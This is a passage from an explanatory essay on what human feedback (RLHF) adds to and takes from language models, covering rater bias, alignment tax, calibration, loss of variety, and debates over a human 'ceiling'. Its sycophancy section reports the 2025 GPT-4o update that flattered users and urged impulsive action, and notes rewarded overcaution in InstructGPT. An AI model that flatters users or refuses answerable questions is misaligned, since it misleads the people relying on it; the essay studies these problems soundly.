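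It doesn't follow that 18.6% of the original verdicts were wrong, because a rater can also be consistently mistaken. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Part of the pattern may come from the scale itself, because someone who scores nearly everything at 95 will have a high average and little room to contradict themselves by 15 points. Scoring the harm of a request is also less clear-cut than choosing the better of two explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, so their results apply more to feedback on values than to feedback on arithmetic.

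Still, developers can't easily avoid inconsistent ratings by hiring different people. Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, and it persisted among raters who passed attention checks. The surest way to detect it is to give raters the same item twice, but the most widely used datasets rarely include such repeats.

### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it leaves

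Suppose raters score an answer on a 100-point scale. Each rater's score is off by a random amount with a typical size σ, and all the scores are off by the same amount $b$ because the raters share a bias. For the average of $n$ independent raters, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

If each rater has a random error of 20 points and all raters share a bias of 10, a single rater's score is typically off by about 22 points. Averaging 25 raters reduces the error to about 11 points, and averaging 10,000 reduces it by less than one point more, to about 10, because the shared bias remains.

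In practice, raters often share some of their errors. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, then $n$ raters are only as reliable as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred raters are about as reliable as nine independent ones, and no number of raters is more reliable than ten independent ones.

Developers seldom collect a hundred ratings of one answer, but training a reward model on thousands of comparisons has a similar averaging effect. If two answers have a reward gap of 2, raters choose the better one 88% of the time. If distraction makes them choose at random in a fifth of comparisons, that falls to 80%, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.4. The better answer still gets the higher reward, and a smaller β in the reinforcement learning step would compensate for the reduced gap.

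Now suppose that the raters are fully attentive but all treat a confident tone as worth 1.5 points of reward. A correct but hesitant answer that should win by 1 point will lose by half a point, and raters will choose the confident, wrong answer 62% of the time. More comparisons would only give the reward model a more exact estimate of the wrong preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists this preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert raters to address it. It also lists a tendency to find longer answers more helpful, for which it recommends evaluations that control for length.

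A less obvious source of shared error is what raters believe about the model's abilities. Suppose two raters are choosing a robot's route, either a short one along a cliff or a long one inland. Both want the robot to arrive in one piece, but a rater who thinks it never stumbles will prefer the cliff, while one who thinks it is clumsy will prefer to go inland. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a study with human participants which confirmed that beliefs about a system's abilities significantly affect people's preferences, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. In the paper's simulations, it was often a mistake for raters to assume that the system would act perfectly. Underestimating the model could matter more for the ceiling claim, because raters who all do so might keep steering it towards cautious answers when it could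 have managed ambitious ones.

The design of the task can also push everyone's answers in the same direction. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes how changes to the interface and other interventions can bring people's stated preferences closer to the formula an algorithm assumes. It also cites earlier findings that people change their answers when they believe they are training a system, sometimes overriding their judgment to teach it what they think it should do.

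The raters' own condition can also affect their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that averaging requires every choice to be a noisy sample of the same stable preference. If hundreds of people hurry through tasks that arrive at seven in the evening, as some of Mercor's workers described to Dzieza, they may all skim long answers in the same way, and their errors won't cancel. This pattern would be hard to find afterwards, because preference datasets often record when a rater made a choice but don't reliably record who made it.

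Rubrics reduce random error, because people are more likely to agree on whether an answer contains a long word than on whether it is "helpful". But a rubric can also turn one person's oversight into a shared error. If the person writing the moon-landing rubric forgets to require that the answer be true, everyone who grades with it will make the same omission, and so will any model that takes over the grading. Experts should make fewer such oversights when they write rubrics, though people with the same professional training may well overlook some of the same things.

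Raters' shared preference for long answers is an error only when their ratings are used as evidence, for instance of whether a proof is valid or a diagnosis is correct. High agreement doesn't show that such ratings are accurate, because a shared bias also makes raters agree more often.

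## What does human feedback add to a model's abilities, and what does it take away?

The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other on only about three comparisons in four, but their feedback still changed GPT-3 a great deal. Raters preferred a small InstructGPT to a far larger GPT-3, and when both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that began with a few examples of good answers, it did considerably better, but raters still chose InstructGPT 71% of the time. The model hadn't simply learned the tastes of forty people, since contractors who had supplied none of the training data liked it about as much as those who had.

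Some of the gains were in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. (The smallest InstructGPT was an exception, and did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size.)

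Other gains look more like better instruction-following. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog. Hardly any of the feedback was in French, so GPT-3 must already have been able to write French, and the feedback taught it to carry out requests. InstructGPT was also better at following bad instructions. It wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but much more when told to be toxic.

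The benefits can extend to material that the raters never saw. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then tested it on news articles as well. RLHF worked better than training the model to imitate human summaries on both, and it also generalised better, particularly when the test material differed more from the training material. GPT-4 judged the summaries in place of people, and the researchers had checked its judgements against human preferences.

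None of these results settles whether feedback gives a model any new knowledge or skill.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in the first stage of training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for the later training.

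"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes a 65-billion-parameter base model trained to imitate 1,000 example answers, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. About 750 of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, the researchers wrote another 200, and 50 came from an existing collection. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples, most likely because its examples were better and more varied. In smaller experiments, adding more examples of the same kind did little.

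The result is impressive, but those percentages include ties, and GPT-4's answer was strictly better in the other 57% of comparisons. DaVinci003 came from a different base model, so some of LIMA's advantage over it may come from that difference rather than from fine-tuning. LIMA used no preference comparisons, but it still relied on a kind of human rating, because the researchers picked its Stack Exchange answers partly by how many votes they had received.

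Later critics disputed the idea that a few examples are enough. According to *EvoLM* (2025), Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) found that performance kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, much as it does in the first stage of training. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting only a model's last layer wasn't enough for reasoning tasks. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) takes the middle position that much of what chat training changes is a narrow set of stylistic words, but that reasoning may be less superficial.

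Part of the trouble is that nobody had said what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition. The complexity of a task $T$ at a score of $\delta$, given a model with parameters $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

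The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a few extra parameters, but its length doesn't include the base model. According to the hypothesis, many hard tasks need only a short program once a base model is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

Some of the programs that worked were tiny. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base models scored between 3% and 30% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters, to 72%. A program that small can't have contained the mathematics, although finding it took a lot of searching through training data, which the measure ignores.

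The same experiments also show where the hypothesis fails. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the researchers could raise the base model's score to at most 58%, which took a program of about 6 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After all of the developers' later training, SmolLM3 reached 83%, and a program larger than about a kilobyte made little further difference. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, because the later training included practice problems from the same source as the test. Later training therefore made existing ability much easier to reach, and apparently added some new ability.

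*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the base model was right in 56% of single attempts and the fully trained reasoning version in 93%. But when each model had 16 attempts at every problem, all of them solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once. The base model could already solve nearly all the problems, but not reliably. The higher single-attempt accuracy is still a very large improvement for someone who asks once and acts on the answer.

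However, very little of Olmo 3's later training came directly from human raters. The model was trained to imitate other models' answers, then on comparisons partly judged by a model, and finally with outcome rewards. Tests of the performance claim on recent models often have this problem, because experiments usually measure the effect of all later training rather than the raters' share.

### The alignment tax

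A drop in a model's score can mean that training has erased an ability or only made the model less likely to use it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practical handbook, suggests ways to tell which has happened. If a few examples in the prompt, or more careful instructions, bring the ability back, it was only suppressed. If the base model succeeds and the adjusted model fails completely, training has probably erased the ability, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Sampling many answers also helps, as the Olmo results show.

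The best-known drop is the alignment tax, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines as a model's score on general tests before the later training minus its score afterwards. InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension, French translation and choosing sensible endings for passages (a test called HellaSwag). Ouyang and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading scores. Mixing the original kind of training text back in worked better. It raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and raters liked the resulting model just as much, though it still trailed GPT-3 on reading and translation.

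That remedy shows that a model can please raters without most of the loss. Because it prevented some of the damage during training, it doesn't show whether the unmixed model still contained the lost skill.

Newer models can pay the tax too. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), the starting point is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already been through its developer's later training. More training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference comparisons, had these effects:

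| Test | Before | After training on all comparisons | After training on a random subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge across subjects (MMLU) | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 83.6 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| General average | 76.9 | 71.5 | 74.8 |
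| Helpfulness | 61.6 | 65.4 | 64.8 |

The random subset produced 84% of the gain in helpfulness with 39% of the general loss, so most of the loss came with little extra helpfulness. Scores for knowledge fell by less than three points, while scores for following exact instructions, such as a word limit, fell by ten. This looks more like a change of habits than forgetting, although the drop of almost nine points in mathematics is harder to explain that way. The test is also rather harsh, since HH-RLHF dates from 2022 and the model had already learned from newer material.

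Developers can avoid the tax altogether. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes replacing 5% of the material in a reinforcement learning run with tasks aimed at good behaviour. The resulting model matched or beat one trained with the same computing power on the usual material. It scored 76% against 72% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 31% against 23% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. This kind of training doesn't require human raters, so the result is better evidence that good behaviour is compatible with ability than that human ratings are harmless.

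*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites work by Munjal and colleagues in which base models outperformed their adjusted versions on reasoning tests. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that developers should measure safety, raters' preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable. That seems right, because the alignment tax is real for particular models and training sets but varies too much to be an inevitable result of human feedback.

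### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it is 70% confident in are right. A model can lose calibration without getting more answers wrong, and this seems to have happened to GPT-4.

GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Human feedback added almost nothing to this kind of performance. 1cademy's *Origin of GPT-4 Exam Capabilities in Pre-training*, a summary on an educational website, gives the average score on multiple-choice exams as 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. But the model's probabilities became a less reliable guide to its accuracy after post-training, according to 1cademy's *Degradation of Model Calibration from Post-Training Alignment*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap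 between probability and accuracy rose from under one percentage point to about seven.

The reweighting formula, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), shows how human feedback can make a model overconfident without changing its exam score. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. When the base model gives the more likely answer a 70% chance, that answer is correct 70% of the time. If the reward model can't separate the questions where that answer is correct from those where it is wrong, the answer earns 0.7 on average and the other earns 0.3. With β at 0.25, the odds of the more likely answer rise by a factor of $e^{0.4/0.25}$, or about 5, which takes its probability from 70% to 92%. It is still correct only 70% of the time, and the exam score doesn't change because the same answer is still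 the more likely one.

| Base model's probability, equal to its accuracy | After feedback | After flattening at temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 62% |
| 70% | 92% | 73% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90% |

The last column shows why this loss is often easy to repair. Raising a model's temperature flattens its probabilities, and a temperature of 2.5 divides the logarithm of the odds by 2.5. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reported that this one adjustment largely fixed the calibration of a model trained with RLHF. The model's probabilities still contained the information about how sure it should be, but on a distorted scale. In effect, RLHF changes the probabilities from a forecast of what text comes next to a description of which answer the model will give.

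Most users never see those probabilities. They see phrases such as "certainly" or "I'm about 90% sure", which adjusting the temperature doesn't correct. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher whatever their quality, which teaches a chat model to sound surer than it should. Human feedback can also make a model too cautious. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, answered that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that they caused InstructGPT's caution by telling raters to reward humility.

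### Loss of variety

The best-documented loss from human feedback is in the variety of a model's answers. Asked for a metaphor about time, most chatbots will probably say that it is a river, while base models give much more varied answers.

Kirk and colleagues had each of their models answer 500 prompts 16 times. They compared the answers by wording, by meaning and by whether they contradicted one another. Models trained with RLHF gave much less varied answers to the same prompt than models trained by imitation alone. On some of the measures, their answers to different prompts were also more alike, which suggests that they had come to write in one general way whatever the prompt.

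One cause is that raters like what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked at 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompts that raters had scored as equally correct. The raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model considered it more likely, which is a good stand-in for how conventional it is. The researchers describe this as an extra term in the reward, equal to α times the logarithm of the answer's starting probability. Among equally good answers, the reweighting formula then gives

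$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1 whenever raters prefer typical answers at all, so the most common answers become even more common. Suppose a base model produces two equally funny jokes about coffee, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the first joke's share rises to 69%. If α stays at 0.1 but β is 0.02, as it was for InstructGPT, the exponent is 6 and the share rises to 92%. Better reward models wouldn't help, because a perfect one would reproduce the raters' preference exactly. More raters wouldn't help either, because raters share this bias.

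But raters can't be the whole explanation, because imitation can do just as much damage. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much variety of meaning Olmo 3 lost at each step, as a share of the base model's variety across 15 tasks:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating answers | Preference comparisons | Outcome rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (a reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
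| Instruct (a chat model) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (outcome rewards only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before it was trained on any preference comparisons. Its 2.3 million examples came from just two other models, and it learned to sound like them. Researchers can sometimes link a model's habit to particular texts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

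Some of the lost variety was only variety in wrong answers. A model that gets a sum wrong in ten different ways is more varied than one that always gets it right. To exclude this kind of loss, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. On short programming problems, 62% of the loss came from removing wrong answers. On following exact instructions, only 17% did, and the rest was lost variety among correct answers. In creative writing, the Think and Instruct versions lost 63% of their variety, but a model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's over 97% of the time. These versions therefore suit a reader who wants one good story better than one who wants twenty different ones.

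#### Getting the variety back

Zhang and colleagues found that much of the missing variety returns if the user asks differently. When asked three times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a chatbot wrote each time about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. When the researchers then asked for five stories at once, each with its probability, the results included stories about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a disc jockey collapsing mid-song.

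They also tested this prompt on Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. On their scale for poems, the base model's variety was 45%. With an ordinary request, variety fell to 21% after imitation and to 11% after training on preferences. When they asked for several poems with probabilities, it stayed at around 30%, about two-thirds of the base model's level. The probabilities may not be necessary, since in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking a model for all the answers it could give worked about as well.

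Karouzos and colleagues seem to contradict this when they conclude that nobody can restore the lost variety at the time of use. But they tested only switching off the model's reasoning before it answered, which made it much less accurate and no more varied. They didn't ask it for several answers at once, so their experiment doesn't rule out that remedy, which is the better one.

Some language models can describe a probability distribution correctly when asked but can't sample from it. Qwen3, a Chinese model, chooses Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, according to *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. In some cases the odds in favour of that option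 were over a million to one, and raising the temperature to 2 would only reduce them to about 1,100 to one. A developer can instead have the model list the options and let an ordinary random number generator choose.

#### How alike are current models?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that different companies' models are converging on the same ideas. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers reportedly fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

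Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 81% of the 750 metaphors for time and the weaver in 14%, but the models also used many other images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so it made the problem look worse than most of the others would have.

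They had a more basic objection to how *Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity. The paper counted two answers as convergent if they scored above 0.8 on a measure of similar meaning, and 61% of pairs did, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. It compared these pairs with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally differ a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Some of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. The 61% rate is still two to three times the rate for different ideas, so the excess is real but much smaller than it first appeared.

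Nobody yet knows how it compares with people. Many human writers might well choose the river too, since Heraclitus was comparing things to rivers 2,500 years ago. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot study to find out, but they suspected that chatbots had written most of the supposedly human answers.

Rewording the request also helped here, though it may not bring out many new ideas. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, their answers varied more in meaning, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

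*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models can also be more varied than the human data they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset. It also finds that further training can correct either too little or too much variety.

#### When sameness becomes a loss of ability

A lack of variety does no harm when a question has one right answer and the model answers it once, but it matters more when a model has to search. A hundred attempts at a hard problem help little if they are all the same. Yue and colleagues (2025), whom Karouzos and colleagues cite, found that base models overtake models trained with outcome rewards when both get a very large number of tries.

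The loss of variety also matters for later training, since reinforcement learning can only reward what a model does. *PRISM* (2026) explains that improvement stalls once a model's attempts have all become versions of one solution. It proposes a training method that lets developers call up different kinds of solution. This method kept attempts at mathematics and programming problems varied during reinforcement learning.

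Zhang and colleagues measured a related loss by having chatbots write 1,000 competition mathematics problems and then training smaller models on them. Problems from ordinary requests lowered the smaller models' average score from 32.8% to 30.6%, while problems from the best version of the new prompt raised it to 37.5%. The chatbots could already write the better problems, but a developer who asked in the ordinary way would not have known.

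### Sycophancy

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them constantly and praised even terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

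Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked helpful on their own. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, results on the usual tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead.

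A slight preference for flattery in the ratings can do this. Suppose a user says that Apollo 11 landed in 1968, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the mistake otherwise. If raters prefer the agreeable answer 52.5% of the time, the reward gap is about 0.1. With β at 0.02, the formula multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 148, so the model agrees 97% of the time. If raters instead prefer the correction 52.5% of the time, the model agrees 0.2% of the time. Real training usually stops short of the exact solution, but a preference too weak to notice in any one rater can still determine how the model behaves.

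Evidence from real models is more mixed than the formula implies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews studies which found that some kinds of sycophancy grow after RLHF, probably because raters favour answers that agree with them, while other kinds don't. Base models can be sycophantic too, because they are trained on a great deal of human conversation. Sycophancy occurs even in theorem proving, where the user's opinion has no bearing on whether a proof is valid.

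Sycophancy makes a model's answers worse, but it usually leaves the underlying knowledge intact. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots factual questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The chatbots often abandoned correct answers that they would presumably have repeated if the user hadn't objected. The simplest remedy for users is therefore to ask without revealing what they hope to hear, although people with a mistaken belief rarely know that they should hide it.

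Later training can also protect against sycophancy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines methods that train a model to give consistent answers, using Llama-3.1-8B models with known faults. These methods raised sycophancy by 19.8% in the base version but barely changed it in the version that had already learned from demonstrations and preferences. The comparison covers only one small family of models and can't show which part of the earlier training protected the model. But it fits OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which one set of rewards restrained the flattery that another encouraged.

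## Why would the people who train a system set a limit on it?

Raters' mistakes can teach a chatbot bad habits, such as flattering its users, and can also keep it from learning good strategies. The best-known argument for the ceiling claim is about the second problem. In most training with human feedback, a rater judges what the system proposes before anyone has tried it. For example, an expert rates a health assistant's advice without following it, or a proposed experiment without running it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call this prejudgement and argue that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover better strategies that its raters undervalue.

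Chess has many such strategies. Sutton, who plays, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that he admires the program AlphaZero for giving up pieces in return for a positional advantage that helps only later. A rater who scored each move on sight might well mark such a sacrifice as a blunder, and training on that score would make the system even less likely to play it. A rater who reported only who won the game would not cause this problem.

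### Opinions in advance and reports afterwards

Silver and Sutton accept rewards supplied by people, as long as those people are reporting their own experience. A person can say whether a cake tasted good, how tired they felt after exercise or how much their head still hurts. Silver and Sutton call these grounded rewards because they come from the system's environment. If an assistant proposes a chocolate cake with beetroot in it, a pastry chef who only reads the recipe may mark it down, while the people who eat the cake may love it. Both ratings are human feedback, but only the chef's would keep the assistant from discovering a good recipe. The argument therefore applies to ratings given without seeing the result, and citing it against human feedback in general is a misreading.

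The two kinds are hard to tell apart in practice. Silver and Sutton's long list of possible grounded signals includes "likes". The ChatGPT users whose thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic were reporting a real reaction, but presumably most had only read the advice and not yet lived with the results. Consequences can also take years to appear. Silver and Sutton concede, for example, that nobody can finish a drug trial overnight.

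They also sketch a way to combine opinions with outcomes. Suppose a user asks for help learning Spanish, and a learned reward function translates that request into something measurable to maximise, such as exam results. The user occasionally rates how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the reward function accordingly. A few human ratings could then guide a great deal of learning. But the user's satisfaction is still the final goal, so a user who never notices that the exam tests the wrong things will keep approving of it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), which sorts training methods by how much continuing human involvement they need, notes that each step away from human involvement introduces a different source of error.

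Later in their essay, Silver and Sutton make the broader claim that systems trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This doesn't follow from their argument about undervalued strategies. Christiano and colleagues' raters could recognise a good backflip without knowing how to program one. Prejudgement rules out the strategies that raters misjudge, and these may be a small part of the strategies they couldn't have thought of themselves.

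### When the human material runs out

Sutton has since put more weight on a different complaint. He told Patel that language models learn to mimic people, and that in ordinary use they have no goal and no way to find out whether they said the right thing. He made an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he said that language models gained enormously by absorbing the internet, but that the internet's limits will eventually hold them back because the world is much bigger than anything people have written down.

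Most developers would reply that models can now generate their own training material. Sutton calls that "a big mistake". Javed, who founded a company called Oak Lab with him, asks who would produce this material if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. He gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. Somebody would have to understand the problem before writing suitable training data, but a drone that learned from its own flights would not need that expert.

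This argument is about how much people can teach a system. Even if it is right, the system might surpass them long before they run out of things to teach it. DeepSeek also reported that synthetic tasks produced nearly all the gains in one of its 2026 models. This is a problem for Sutton, although Javed could fairly answer that engineers designed the pipeline that made the tasks.

In his reply, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel borrows a comparison between human text and fossil fuel. Fossil fuel will run out, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. He points out that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, began by learning from human games of Go and still became superhuman. He also argues that no model could have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by trial and error without first learning from people.

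AlphaGo is good evidence that starting from human examples doesn't fix a system's final level. But it doesn't refute the argument about prejudgement, because AlphaGo got past its human examples by winning games, and the rules of Go determine who wins. The two men disagree less than they seem to. Sutton accepts that prior knowledge and learning needn't conflict in principle, but he objects that in practice, researchers who start from human knowledge have always become too attached to it.

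### What never reaches the learner

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, tries to turn the ceiling claim into a theorem, which he calls "Human-Bounded Intelligence". Each question has a right answer, $Y^*$. People see the question and produce a signal, $S$, such as a label or a ranking. Training turns the signals into a model's parameters, $\Theta$. If the parameters can learn about the right answer only through people, a standard result called the data-processing inequality gives

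$$I(Y^*;\Theta) \le I(Y^*;S)$$

where $I$ measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Nothing done to the signal afterwards can put back what people left out, just as photocopying a blurred page can't sharpen it.

If the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely and a rater is right 70% of the time, the rater's answer carries 0.12 bits of information about the truth. A learner with an error rate of $D$ needs at least $1-H(D)$ bits, where $H(D) = -D\log_2 D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$, so a learner with 0.12 bits has an error rate of at least 30%. A learner with no other information therefore can't do better than repeat the rater's answer.

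Three such raters, if they make their mistakes independently, supply about 0.31 bits. The lowest error rate that the inequality allows falls to 19%, and a simple majority vote achieves 22%. Both rates are lower than that of any single rater. This is consistent with the inequality, because its limit depends on the total information that reaches the learner.

One step in Rodriguez Dominguez's proof also fails because it limits a model's accuracy by the information in its parameters alone, ignoring the information in the question. A model that has learned to recognise even numbers can always classify the next number correctly as even or odd, although its parameters contain no information about which number is coming.

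An earlier version of the argument avoids that mistake. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, counts only the information that feedback adds for a learner who already knows the context. Suppose people might want any one of $M$ equally likely things, and feedback conveys at most $C$ bits about which. In the simplest case, the learner's error rate is at least

$$1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 1,024 possibilities and 4 bits, the learner picks the wrong one at least half the time. With 8 bits, it is wrong at least 10% of the time. Cao concludes that more labels can't overcome the limit if they add no capacity, and that a model trained hard after the useful signal is used up starts to fit its raters' quirks. The formula has no term for the raters' ability.

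Another gap concerns computation. The solution to a sudoku follows from its clues, so solving one adds no information in the sense of the data-processing inequality, but the solver still ends up with something useful. The same is true of deriving a theorem from its axioms. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses this as a paradox, since AlphaZero learned from little more than the rules of its games, and proposes a measure of information suited to learners with limited computing power. Similarly, a model that has learned true things from people could work out consequences that none of them had noticed, without violating the inequality.

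### A theorem that assumes most of its conclusion

Rodriguez Dominguez's main theorem doesn't depend on the faulty step. It has three main assumptions:

1. Everything the learner finds out about the right answers comes through people.
2. With enough data, training finds a rule that fits the human signals as well as possible.
3. Every rule that fits the human signals best makes more errors than the best available rule, by at least some amount $\gamma_H$ greater than zero.

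By the theorem, the trained model will make more errors than the best available rule, by at least $\gamma_H$. The inference is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The two sides of the argument disagree about that assumption, specifically about whether the best fit to human signals differs from the truth, and by how much.

In the paper's summary, Rodriguez Dominguez goes further and claims that such a gap exists whenever human signals don't fully reveal the right answer. Random noise from ordinary carelessness is a counterexample. The paper lists random noise as one of three permanent sources of error, alongside distorted preferences and the limits of language. But with unlimited data and the usual squared-error training, noise that averages to zero adds nothing to the gap.

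He derives a similar limit in six branches of theory and treats their agreement as evidence for it. At least two of the other derivations, one using operators and one using PAC-Bayes bounds, assume the gap again. The most convincing version concerns things people can't tell apart. If two bridge designs look identical to every rater, but one can carry 10 tonnes and the other 6, a learner that relies entirely on what raters can see must give both the same estimate. Its best choice is 8, which is off by 2 tonnes for each bridge.

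The theorem about RLHF is false as stated. In it, raters' scores are the true value plus a bias, and optimising those scores must lead to a worse result unless the bias is the same for every option. Suppose that the answer about the special rocket is truly worth 2 and the one about the Apollo programme 1, and that raters give the rocket answer one point too many. The bias isn't constant, but the rocket answer wins with or without it, so the result is no worse. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the bias would even help. If the rocket answer starts at 5% and the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, optimising the true scores raises its share to 28%, while optimising the biased ones raises it to 74%.

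The step in the proof that relies on "symmetry" is wrong. Rodriguez Dominguez shows that the raters' favourite has at least as much bias as the truly best option, then asserts the reverse without an argument and extends the result to every other option. But another option can have a different bias and still lose because it is worse. A bias does harm only when it changes the winner. If raters had added half a point to the Apollo answer instead, the rocket answer would still have won by 2 to 1.5.

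### Reward models that did worse than a coin

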